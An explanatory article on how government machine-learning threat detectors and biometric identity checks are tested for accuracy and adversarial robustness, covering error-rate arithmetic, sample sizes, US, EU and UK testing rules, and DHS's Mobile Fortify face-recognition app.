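# Accuracy and adversarial robustness testing of government AI for threat detection and biometric authentication

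## The two kinds of system and the errors they make

Government agencies use machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, for two security jobs. Threat detectors examine network traffic, files, behaviour or scanned objects and label them dangerous or harmless. Biometric systems check who people are from a face, fingerprint or iris. Accuracy testing measures how often these systems get ordinary cases wrong, and adversarial robustness testing measures how well they work when somebody is trying to fool them. A wrong answer can leave an intruder inside an agency's network or keep a person from a benefit they are owed.

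The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend the networks of US civilian agencies. Its Einstein sensors watch traffic to and from participating departments and produce terabytes of logs a day. In its December 2024 inventory of AI uses, CISA described a tool that looks for anomalies in those logs by unsupervised learning, in which nobody labels the data as attack or normal beforehand. The tool is an intrusion detection system, a threat detector that watches a network or computer for signs of attack. Human analysts decide which anomalies to pursue. CyberScoop (2026) quoted Tammy Barbour, a CISA official, as saying that automation lets analysts "focus on what matters versus the noise".

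Login.gov is the sign-in service that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for federal and state bodies, including benefits programmes. Its *Program Roadmap* (2025) counts more than 100 million accounts. According to the service's *Identity Verification Overview*, people prove their identity by photographing a driving licence or passport, giving personal details for Login.gov to check against official records, and confirming a phone number. If an agency asks for the stricter check, they also take a selfie. The help page *What Is IAL2?* explains that the system compares the selfie with the photo on the ID and looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera.

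### Scores and thresholds

A face check scores the similarity between two images, and threat detectors commonly score how suspicious an activity is. The system declares a match or raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. A threshold is necessary because two pictures of the same face are never identical. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that sensor noise and the way people present themselves both shift the measurement. The scores of genuine pairs therefore vary, and some overlap with the scores of pairs showing different people. Network traffic has the same problem, since an administrator copying a large database at midnight can look much like someone stealing data.

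When the scores of the two groups overlap, no threshold can separate them without errors, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The counts below are invented to show the arithmetic. The threat detector processes 100 real threats and 9,900 harmless events. The face check makes 1,000 comparisons between images of the same person and 100,000 between images of different people.

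| System and threshold | Right alarms or matches | Misses | False alarms or matches | Rightly no alarm or match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat detector, low | 90 | 10 | 99 | 9,801 |
| Threat detector, high | 70 | 30 | 10 | 9,890 |
| Face check, low | 990 | 10 | 100 | 99,900 |
| Face check, high | 970 | 30 | 10 | 99,990 |

The *detection rate* is the share of real threats that raise an alarm, here 90% at the low threshold and 70% at the high one. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, and it falls from 1% at the low threshold to about 0.1% at the high one. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real threats, and it rises from 48% (90 of 189) to 88% (70 of 80). Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all events that are real threats. This example assumes a base rate of one in a hundred, but real threats are usually far rarer.

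For the face check, the *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that the system wrongly rejects, and the *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that it wrongly declares a match. Raising the threshold increases the FNMR from 1% to 3% and reduces the FMR from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

The arithmetic is the same for both kinds of system, but the errors have different consequences. A false positive from a threat detector wastes an analyst's time, and a miss is the more dangerous error. In a face check, a false match lets the wrong person in. An agency worried mainly about security would therefore lower the threshold on its detector and raise it on its face check. Temoshok and colleagues note that biometric thresholds usually favour a low FMR, because a person wrongly rejected can try again or prove their identity another way.

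FMR and FNMR measure errors in single comparisons, but a visit to a service may include several. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002), a guide from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, reserves the terms *false accept rate* and *false reject rate* for whole transactions. If a system allows three attempts, an impostor can get in by matching on any one of them, so the false accept rate can approach three times the FMR. The false reject rate also includes cases where the camera never captured a usable image, which a vendor's FNMR leaves out.

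Each pair of error rates applies to only one threshold setting, so testers vary the threshold across its range and plot one error rate against the other. Biometricians call the result a detection error trade-off curve. The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), advises against single-number summaries such as the area under the curve, because they average over thresholds that nobody would use. Malware researchers still routinely report these summaries.

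### Verification and identification

Login.gov's face match performs *verification* (1:1), which compares one sample with one reference to check the identity a person claims. *Identification* (1:N) searches a gallery of N people to find out whose sample it is. Its errors are counted per search. The *false-negative identification rate* is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right record, and the *false-positive identification rate* is the share of searches for people who are not enrolled that return someone's record.

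A threshold that works well for verification can be useless for identification, because a search compares one person with many records. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a search through the records of 10,000 other people would produce one false match on average. If the comparisons were independent, about 63% of such searches would produce at least one.

A benefits office may want both kinds of system. Mansfield and Wayman give the example of a social service scheme open only to people who have not already enrolled. Each applicant implicitly claims not to be in the database, and the office checks by searching all of it. Someone fraudulently applying for a second payment wants the system to miss the match, so the security failure here is a false non-match. A false match is unfair to an honest applicant, whom it wrongly identifies as already enrolled.

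### What it means for a system to work

An official who says that a system works may mean that it is accurate on ordinary inputs, robust against an adversary, or reliable in service. Good results on one of these are weak evidence about the others.

The error rates above describe *accuracy*. In biometrics, the ordinary impostor is a *zero-effort impostor*, someone who presents their own unaltered face or finger for comparison with another person's record. The ISO/IEC standard explicitly excludes from its scope people who deliberately try to subvert the system. Temoshok and colleagues do not accept a biometric alone as proof of identity because the FMR does not account for active impersonation.

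*Adversarial robustness* is how well performance holds when an attacker chooses the inputs. *Operational reliability* covers the rest of what users experience: whether the service is up, how quickly it answers, how often it fails to capture an image, and what operators do with the output. Even an accurate detector protects nobody if no analyst opens its alarms. The standard covers capture failures and the number of people a system can process per hour, but not availability or maintenance.

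A malware classifier can be accurate without being robust. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a standard machine-learning model on 2.6 million files from 52 weeks and tested it on 606,000 files from the next 12 weeks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 94.48% of the malware. They then collected 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all passed as clean on first submission, but that several of those products recognised as malware a month or more later. On a measure that combines precision and detection rate across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.997 on the ordinary files and 0.572 on the evasive ones.

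Part of that fall comes from the mix of files in each test. The ordinary test had equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, whereas the evasive files made up only about 2% of theirs, and precision falls when threats are rare. A fairer comparison, which doesn't depend on the mix, is how often the model ranks a random malicious file and a random harmless one in the wrong order. It did so about 0.3% of the time with ordinary malware and 4.6% with the evasive kind, roughly fifteen times as often. The evasive files were harder to tell from harmless software, and novelty is a poor explanation for this, because they came from all 64 weeks of collection, most of which the training data also covered.

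### Threat models and the places an attacker can act

A system's measured robustness depends on how capable an attacker the tester assumes. The assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can change are called a *threat model*. The evasive files in EMBER2024 represent malware that had got past other companies' products, with no sign that its makers had targeted this particular model. An attacker who had a copy of the model and could keep trying variants until one passed would presumably do better.

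A threat model must also specify where the attacker acts. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies chapter on testing US Air Force systems, starts from the ordinary definition of an attack surface, the points where someone can enter a system, affect it or extract data from it. With machine learning, the attack surface also includes the training data and the scene in front of the sensor. The examples below are illustrative.

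| Where the attacker acts | Threat detector | Face check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plants doctored files so that the detector learns to pass them | Slips altered faces into the training images |
| Object or person sensed | Rewrites malware, or disguises a weapon | Wears a mask or holds up a photo (a presentation attack) |
| Sensor | Disables a network sensor | Tampers with the camera |
| Data path | Alters logs on their way to analysis | Feeds in forged video that bypasses the camera (an injection attack) |
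| Stored records | Edits the list of known threats | Swaps the enrolled reference for their own |

Faces and fingerprints are particularly exposed because they are not secrets. Temoshok and colleagues point out that anyone can photograph a face, lift a fingerprint from a glass or capture an iris with a good camera. The National Academies committee judges, however, that conventional break-ins to the surrounding software and networks frequently outweigh the new attacks on the AI itself, and that strong cyber defence is the first protection against most of them.

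### How many trials a low error rate needs

Suppose a tester runs 300 comparisons and sees no errors. The true error rate need not be zero; the tester may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

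Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Under this *rule of three*, no errors in *n* independent trials puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the error rate. The 300 clean comparisons therefore support only a claim of 1% or less. Supporting a claim that the FMR is at most 1 in 10,000, the level that Temoshok and colleagues require, takes 30,000 clean comparisons.

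A tester has to observe some errors to measure an error rate rather than only bound it. A companion rule of thumb in the standard is to observe at least 30 errors, which gives 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one.

Each independent comparison between strangers requires two new people, so 30,000 comparisons would take 60,000 volunteers. Testers therefore tend to ask fewer people to make more attempts each. The rule of three then understates how high the error rate could be, because errors cluster in particular people. Biometricians call people whom a system persistently fails to recognise "goats".

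In an extreme case, a system always rejects 1% of people and never rejects anyone else, so its true FNMR is 1%. A tester who recruits 100 people and has each try ten times has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of the people the system rejects. The tester would then record 1,000 attempts without an error and report an error rate below 0.3%. If 1,000 different people each tried once, the chance of recording no errors would be about 1 in 23,000. Repeat visits are still useful, and ISO/IEC accept that they often reduce uncertainty more for the same money than recruiting a few extra volunteers would. But the tester has to calculate the uncertainty from the number of people, not only the number of attempts.

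Test samples can also be correlated in threat detection. Joyce and colleagues discarded near-duplicate files within each week of collection, yet 12 malware families still supplied 34% of the malicious files in their training and test sets. Ten thousand variants of one family provide much less evidence about a detector's accuracy than ten thousand independent threats. The rule of three also can't bound the error rate against an adversary, however many trials are run, because it assumes that future cases come from the same population as the test cases, and an attacker chooses cases that will get through.

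### Technology, scenario and operational tests

A *technology test* runs software on stored data. Every algorithm gets the same files, the tester knows the right answers, and anyone with the data can repeat the test. The developers must not have seen the test data beforehand. NIST's long-running evaluation of face recognition algorithms and the EMBER2024 experiment are both technology tests. A *scenario test* puts volunteers in front of a complete system in a setting that imitates the real one, and an *operational test* measures a system in live use on the people or traffic it serves. Mansfield and Wayman suggest that a buyer might run the three in that order, narrowing the candidates at each stage.

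Error rates can be much higher with live volunteers than with stored images. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, worked with GSA to test five commercial products that compare a selfie with an ID. The 3,991 participants used their own mobile devices and, according to GSA, completed the steps by themselves outside a laboratory. Three of the five products relied on face-matching algorithms that NIST had tested. Even so, the best product rejected 10.5% of genuine people and the worst rejected 53.1%.

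A rejection could have come from a blurred photo, the document check or the liveness check (the test that a real person is present) as easily as from the face matcher. The percentages also leave out people who gave up partway, some of them for technical reasons, so real applicants may well have more trouble than the percentages indicate. An agency that bought a system based only on the algorithm's test results would have had little warning of these problems.

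Operational tests avoid the artificiality, but testers know much less about what they are measuring. Nobody can be sure who was in front of the camera, and conditions change from one week to the next, so the results are not repeatable. When a threat detector is in live use, analysts can work out its precision by investigating every alarm, but the detection rate also requires a count of the threats that raised no alarm.

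## Which government systems must be tested

Whether an agency has to run any of these tests depends mostly on what it uses the system for. The main rule for US federal agencies is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum usually known by its number, M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for the executive branch, issued it in April 2025 to replace a Biden administration memorandum. It calls for faster AI adoption but keeps minimum safeguards, including testing, for uses with serious consequences.

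### What makes a use high-impact

The safeguards apply to *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on a person's rights or privacy, on their access to jobs, housing, credit or government services, on health and safety, on critical infrastructure or public safety, or on strategic assets such as classified information. Whether a system is high-impact depends more on its use than on its software, so the same face matcher may qualify when a police officer uses it but not when it unlocks an employee's phone.

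A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't rule out that status just by showing that an officer reviews the output. The agency can still argue that the output was not a *principal* basis for the officer's action, and OMB provides no way to measure how heavily the officer relied on it.

To narrow the room for argument, OMB lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Four of them matter for threat detection and biometrics:

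- controlling access to government facilities, or keeping them secure;
- in law enforcement, identifying people or suspects by biometrics and detecting weapons or violent activity;
- identification (1:N) by biometrics in publicly accessible spaces;
- controlling access, by biometrics or other means, to the IT systems through which people reach benefits.

The last of these appears to cover Login.gov's selfie check. A weapons scanner at the door of a federal building falls under the category for government facilities, but an airport checkpoint is not clearly a government facility or a law enforcement context. An agency running a checkpoint would have to rely on the general definition, under which a system that decides which bags get searched plausibly affects public safety.

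Agencies can rebut the presumption. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The agency must then publish a summary of the determination and its justification, as far as law and government-wide policy allow.

### The duty to test

Before deploying a high-impact use, an agency must test it and plan how to reduce its risks, in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". It must also complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data quality, likely effects on privacy and civil rights, costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system for adverse effects on its performance and security, and for changes in the system, its data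 or its context of use.

OMB sets no maximum error rate or sample size, and it does not require anyone outside the agency to run the test. The memorandum lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation" among the things that create risk, with the example of someone deliberately inducing an AI to misclassify an input, but its testing requirement does not cover such attacks. An agency could test a malware detector on ordinary files, leave out the evasive malware that Joyce and colleagues collected, and truthfully report that it had tested the detector.

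A careful official might read "expected real-world outcomes" to include attacks, since anyone who screens for weapons or impostors expects some people to try to get through. That is probably the better reading, but the text doesn't require it.

The memorandum's lack of numbers is easier to defend, because it covers translation software, benefit decisions and weapons scanners, and no single error rate would suit them all. More specialised rules can set error rates, as NIST's identity guidelines do for face and fingerprint matching, but there is no comparable federal standard for network intrusion detectors.

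Agencies often buy systems without getting access to the source code, model or data. OMB then requires them to test another way, such as by sending queries to the service and observing the outputs, or by giving evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining the results. Querying is the stronger method because the agency can measure error rates on cases it chooses and try some attacks, though not those that depend on knowing the model's internals. An agency that hands over its data has to trust the vendor to run the test honestly and not to train on the examples afterwards. In its procurement advice, OMB recommends that agencies make sure vendors are not training their systems on the test data.

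### Waivers, pilots and exclusions

A chief AI officer may waive any minimum practice for a particular system, but only after finding in writing, from a risk assessment specific to that system, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

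The phrase about impediments appeared in an earlier OMB draft, where the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected that agencies would meet the standard too easily and the public would never hear of the waivers. Publishing summaries partly addresses the second complaint. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to count waivers even for uses that they keep out of their public inventories. The first complaint still applies, because the chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI adoption, decides what counts as an unacceptable impediment.

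Pilot programmes are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must let the people affected opt in and out where possible, and must still apply the minimum practices "where practicable".

The memorandum does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, a legal category that includes military command and control, intelligence activities and classified networks. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact rules altogether. The Department of Defense must follow the minimum practices for systems outside that category, but it need not publish an inventory of individual uses, so outsiders can't check whether it complies.

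### Why network defence gets lighter treatment

Network intrusion detection is not on the list of fifteen categories, so an official can decide that an intrusion detector is not high-impact without explaining why. The official would have to explain that decision in writing for a listed use.

The reporting rules are also lighter. Agencies normally describe each AI use separately in their annual inventory, but the OMB guidance lists twenty widely used kinds of AI that an agency may report collectively. These include meeting schedulers, travel booking, AI for "managing or implementing security controls", and face recognition that unlocks phones and other devices. An agency must report any such use individually if it is high-impact, but the agency itself decides whether it is.

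OMB's reason is that so many commercial products now include AI that reporting each one individually would not be feasible. An agency may run antivirus software with a machine-learning component on every computer, and a separate entry for each installation would tell the public little. There is also a case for secrecy, because the inventory asks for the vendor and a description of the data used to train and evaluate the model, which would help an attacker choose what to practise against. Security tools also already go through a separate approval process before an agency can use them.

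None of this quite justifies leaving the detector untested. Agencies may already withhold sensitive details from their public inventories, so they can test a detector without publishing those details. The commodity argument is weakest for tools like the one CISA built to find anomalies in its Einstein logs, because such tools protect many departments at once and no other customer has tested them.

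The definition of high-impact AI could cover such a tool, since it includes significant effects on critical infrastructure and on sensitive or classified information. A system that blocks traffic automatically would be a good candidate. A tool that only ranks events is easier to describe as support for human analysts. But if the analysts never look at the events it ranks low, its output determines which attacks they miss. OMB recognises this kind of risk elsewhere in the memorandum by including cases in which an AI application "silently declines to take an action".

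Self-reporting in this area has a poor record. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the two cybersecurity entries in the AI inventory of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and found that one was not AI. DHS was not verifying whether entries were correctly described, and it had not ensured that the data behind the other cybersecurity entry was reliable.

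### What security authorisation and NIST's guidance add

The separate approval is called an *authorisation to operate*. Before an agency runs an information system, it selects security controls from a catalogue that NIST maintains, assessors check those controls, and a senior official accepts the remaining risk. The controls include who can log in, how quickly staff install patches and whether the agency monitors for attacks. An assessor can therefore confirm that a detector is in place, maintained and protected from tampering. But the catalogue sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate, so an authorised detector may still miss most attacks. OMB keeps this process separate from the acceptance of AI risk, and neither substitutes for the other.

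In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of *control overlays*, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. One covers predictive AI, which classifies or scores inputs, and would suit both intrusion detectors and face matchers. NIST circulated an early draft of this overlay for discussion at the start of 2026.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The part on defence is the closest NIST has come to guidance specifically for AI-based threat detectors.

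Both projects were still drafts in early 2026. They would give agencies a more specific list of protections, such as those against tampering with training data or models. But the Profile is voluntary and describes outcomes to aim for but sets no passing threshold. An overlay also binds an agency only once the agency or OMB adopts it.

### The duty in practice: Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, has used since 20 May 2025, nearly seven weeks after OMB issued its memorandum. An agent photographs a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the image to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, whose systems search records and return possible matches with biographical details. DHS confirmed in its January 2026 inventory that the Japanese company NEC supplies the face recognition technology,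 according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*.

Biometric identification in law enforcement is one of the presumed categories, and DHS classified the app as high-impact. Eight months after the app went live, ICE's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* still listed pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and the independent review as "in-progress". Monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe and an appeal process were also unfinished. The same entry records that the app had an authorisation to operate, so it had security approval even though, by ICE's own account, the agency had not yet established how often the app names the wrong person.

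Whether this broke the rules in January is arguable. OMB requires testing and assessment before deployment, and the app went live after the memorandum took effect. But the memorandum also gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the minimum practices in place, and it required them to stop using noncompliant systems only after that date. DHS could argue that it still had time to comply. Critics could answer that the extra time was for documentation and that testing was still due before deployment.

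ICE also stated that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models, because CBP owns and operates them. This division of labour is reasonable if CBP tests the matching under the conditions in which ICE uses it. Photographs that agents take in the street differ from those taken at a passport desk, and error rates can rise sharply outside controlled conditions, as the GSA trial with volunteers' own phones showed. ICE could have measured the error rates without access to CBP's models by photographing a few thousand consenting people in realistic conditions, some with records in the system and some without, and counting the errors. OMB prescribes this kind of test for systems that an agency can't inspect.

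The size of the search makes accuracy especially important. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found that the app draws on government databases holding more than 1.2 billion face images. If a search covered all of them, a false match rate of one in a billion would produce an average of about one false match per search. Individual searches may well cover much smaller galleries, and a test would also have to establish whether they do.

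DHS says the app helps officers confirm identities in the field when they have little information, and its AI inventory describes the output only as "possible matches". WIRED's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* pointed out that DHS has elsewhere presented the app as a way to "determine or verify" identity, which this kind of face recognition cannot do. It produces a candidate, and an officer needs other evidence to confirm who the person is.

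Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, has said that ICE officials described a facial recognition match as a "definitive determination" of a person's status, even when a birth certificate contradicts it, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. If agents treat matches this way, a false match could lead directly to a citizen's detention.

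Others want the app withdrawn. A coalition led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) called on ICE to stop using face recognition in the field, noting that people can't opt out and that ICE keeps the data for 15 years, including data on US citizens. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet* adds that ICE deployed the app while it was still in beta testing. Illinois has sued. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*, the state's complaint discusses the app alongside the rollback of DHS's own safeguards, including a 2023 directive that had set department-wide requirements for face recognition, such as bias testing.

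ICE has been planning to extend the technology. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that more than a thousand agencies could receive an app that checks immigration status from a face, and *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) found that some local police already had access by June 2026. OMB counts a significant change in the context of use as a "significant modification", and an impact assessment must state how the agency will reassess the system after one. An expansion on this scale would seem to qualify. M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, though, so DHS would have to reassess the system on behalf of police forces it does not run.

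### The revised inventory

Mobile Fortify at least carried the high-impact label. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active high-impact uses in the January inventory, and 46 more that DHS had presumed high-impact but then determined were not. For most of the 46, DHS reasoned that the AI played a supporting role. One is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help officers find people. DHS argued that the tool only supplies addresses in a standard format, and that officers review the leads before they act.

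In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls this kind of defence a fallacy because people who review a machine's output do not necessarily decide independently of it. The objection is persuasive for a tool that selects where officers go, because they may never examine the places it leaves out. But DHS is right that OMB's definition requires more than some influence on a decision. An address extractor could also make errors that an officer would easily notice. The dispute would be easier to settle if DHS published how often officers reject the leads.

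The April deadline passed before DHS brought its public entries up to date. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported in July that the department had posted a revision, months late, with most of the risk management sections for high-impact uses now filled in. Several changes went the other way:

- CBP reclassified a mobile identity service for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason and removed the risk management information it had previously published.
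- ICE moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to the status of a pilot, also without explanation, and deleted its safeguard entries.
- DHS downgraded a visa database search that uses face recognition to detect fraud, but here it explained that the outputs were not a principal basis for any decision.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, credited DHS for revisiting the inventory and for upgrading one airport screening tool to high-impact. He objected that entries give less detail just when DHS decides a system is less risky, which is when readers most need an explanation. His colleague Quinn Anex-Ries asked what had been happening between April and July to systems with no documented safeguards. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. The late publication doesn't prove that the safeguards were late, since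 ICE and CBP might have finished the work in April and been slow to post it.

Mobile Fortify stayed in service and kept its high-impact label. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), which dates the revision to 12 June, quotes ICE's new answer on monitoring: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gives no monitoring results or error rate, and OMB does not ask for them. OMB's inventory form has a multiple-choice question on whether an agency has tested a high-impact system, but no field for the results. GAO could therefore conclude in February that the inventory contained the required information, even though the public still did not know how accurate the app was.

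Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards. Earlier inventories also had gaps. Records from a lawsuit, described in Lawfare, show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23.

In October 2026, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that DHS's revised AI directive, in force since September, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions. Bowman objected that such a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so on paper the officer can't use one to avoid M-25-21, which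 requires annual recertification and reports to OMB. Critics doubt that this will restrain an officer who wants to grant a waiver. ICE has said, in answer to questions about a different surveillance contract, that its AI remains subject to governance, documentation and reporting rules, and that its information office will check the uses against the directive.

### The European Union

European law deals with adversaries more directly. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. Providers, meaning those who develop a system or market it under their own name, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used to measure this. Where appropriate, they must also protect it against poisoning of its training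 data and against inputs designed to make it err. Article 9 requires them to test the system before it goes into service, against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

The EU sets no error rate either, and European bodies are still writing the technical standards that will largely determine what "appropriate" means. But a provider that tested only with ordinary inputs would struggle to show that it met Article 15, whereas a US agency that did the same could plausibly claim to have met M-25-21.

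The US and EU rules cover different uses. The EU list of high-risk uses includes *remote biometric identification*, meaning identification without the active involvement of the people concerned, but expressly excludes systems used only for verification. OMB presumes that the selfie check used to open a benefits account is high-impact, but the same check falls outside the EU's biometric category. The EU reasons that verification has a minor effect on people's rights compared with scanning crowds. That is a fair comparison of privacy risks, but it gives little weight to honest applicants who are locked out.

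A European counterpart to Mobile Fortify would count as high-risk, because the list separately covers systems that identify people for immigration and border control. Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using real-time remote identification in public spaces, with narrow exceptions such as searching for abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act also has an exemption resembling OMB's "principal basis" criterion. A listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals.

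The EU AI Act also places few testing requirements on AI for network defence. It classifies AI used as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk. But according to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. The recitals also exclude biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity or data protection from the high-risk category. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

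Article 15 does not yet apply to anyone. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate to 2 August 2028. Systems already in service on those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

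### The United Kingdom

Britain has relied on general law and guidance rather than a statutory testing duty like Article 15. Central government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. A government code of practice on AI security, published in January 2025, is voluntary.

The courts have imposed a partial duty to test. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken equality law by never satisfying itself that its live face recognition software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, and the court did not accept this as an excuse. The ruling has the same effect as OMB's provision for systems an agency can't inspect, but it covers only bias, not attacks. In December 2025, the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal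 framework for police use of face recognition and similar technologies.

### Duties by type of system

The table shows the US and EU positions for the main types of system. The EU column describes the position once the postponed rules apply.

| System | US: M-25-21 | EU: AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion or malware detector | No presumption; testing required only if the agency finds the use high-impact; collective reporting otherwise | Generally none if used solely for cybersecurity |
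| Weapons detector | Presumed high-impact in law enforcement and at government facilities; airports unclear | Not a listed use; separate aviation security law governs airport equipment |
| Face search by police or immigration officers (1:N) | Presumed high-impact | High-risk; real-time police use in public mostly banned |
| Selfie check for access to benefits (1:1) | Presumed high-impact | None under the biometric category |
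| Face unlock on a staff phone (1:1) | No presumption; collective reporting unless high-impact | None |
| Military or intelligence system | Excluded if part of a national security system; intelligence agencies exempt from the high-impact rules | Excluded if used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

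## Accuracy of threat detection when real threats are rare

Since none of these rules sets error rates for threat detectors, each agency has to decide what counts as a good result. If real threats are rare enough, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false, even if it has a high detection rate and a low false positive rate.

### From error rates to precision

Let *d* be the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate. Out of all events, a share *bd* are real threats that raise an alarm, and a share (1 − *b*)*f* are harmless events that raise one. Precision is the first share divided by the total:

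precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Bayes' rule converts the chance of an alarm given a threat into the chance of a threat given an alarm. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, ten of them malicious, and the detector has a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate.

| | Events per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9.9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

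Only about 1% of the alarms are real. The detector is still informative, since an alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by *d*/*f*, or 990. But the odds start at about 1 in 100,000, so they end up at about 1 in 100.

Even if the detector caught every threat, precision would stay at about 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

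Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, was the first to press this point. He imagined a small office whose computers logged a million records a day, 20 of them left by two intrusions. With perfect detection and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be real. He found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more events but attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

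The calculation is too pessimistic in treating every event separately, because an intruder usually has to take several steps and catching one of them may be enough. A system can also check its alarms against other evidence. If a second check kept 95% of the real threats and only 1% of the false alarms, about nine real threats and ten false alarms would remain each day, and precision would rise to 48%. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which they often won't. For example, a midnight backup may resemble data theft in both its volume and its destination.

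### What a test report has to state

A false positive rate means little without the unit it applies to. On Axelsson's network, a rate of 0.1% per log record would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. If the detector grouped the records into events of ten, the same rate per event would produce 100.

An agency also has to compare the number of alarms with the number of people available to investigate them. If each alarm takes ten minutes, the 1,010 alarms in the example would keep 21 analysts busy for a full eight-hour shift. A team of three could investigate 144, or about one in seven. If they chose at random, they would find one or two of the ten threats, so although the system flags 99% of threats, the team would find only about 14%. Ranking the alarms by score should improve on that, but the agency would have to test by how much.

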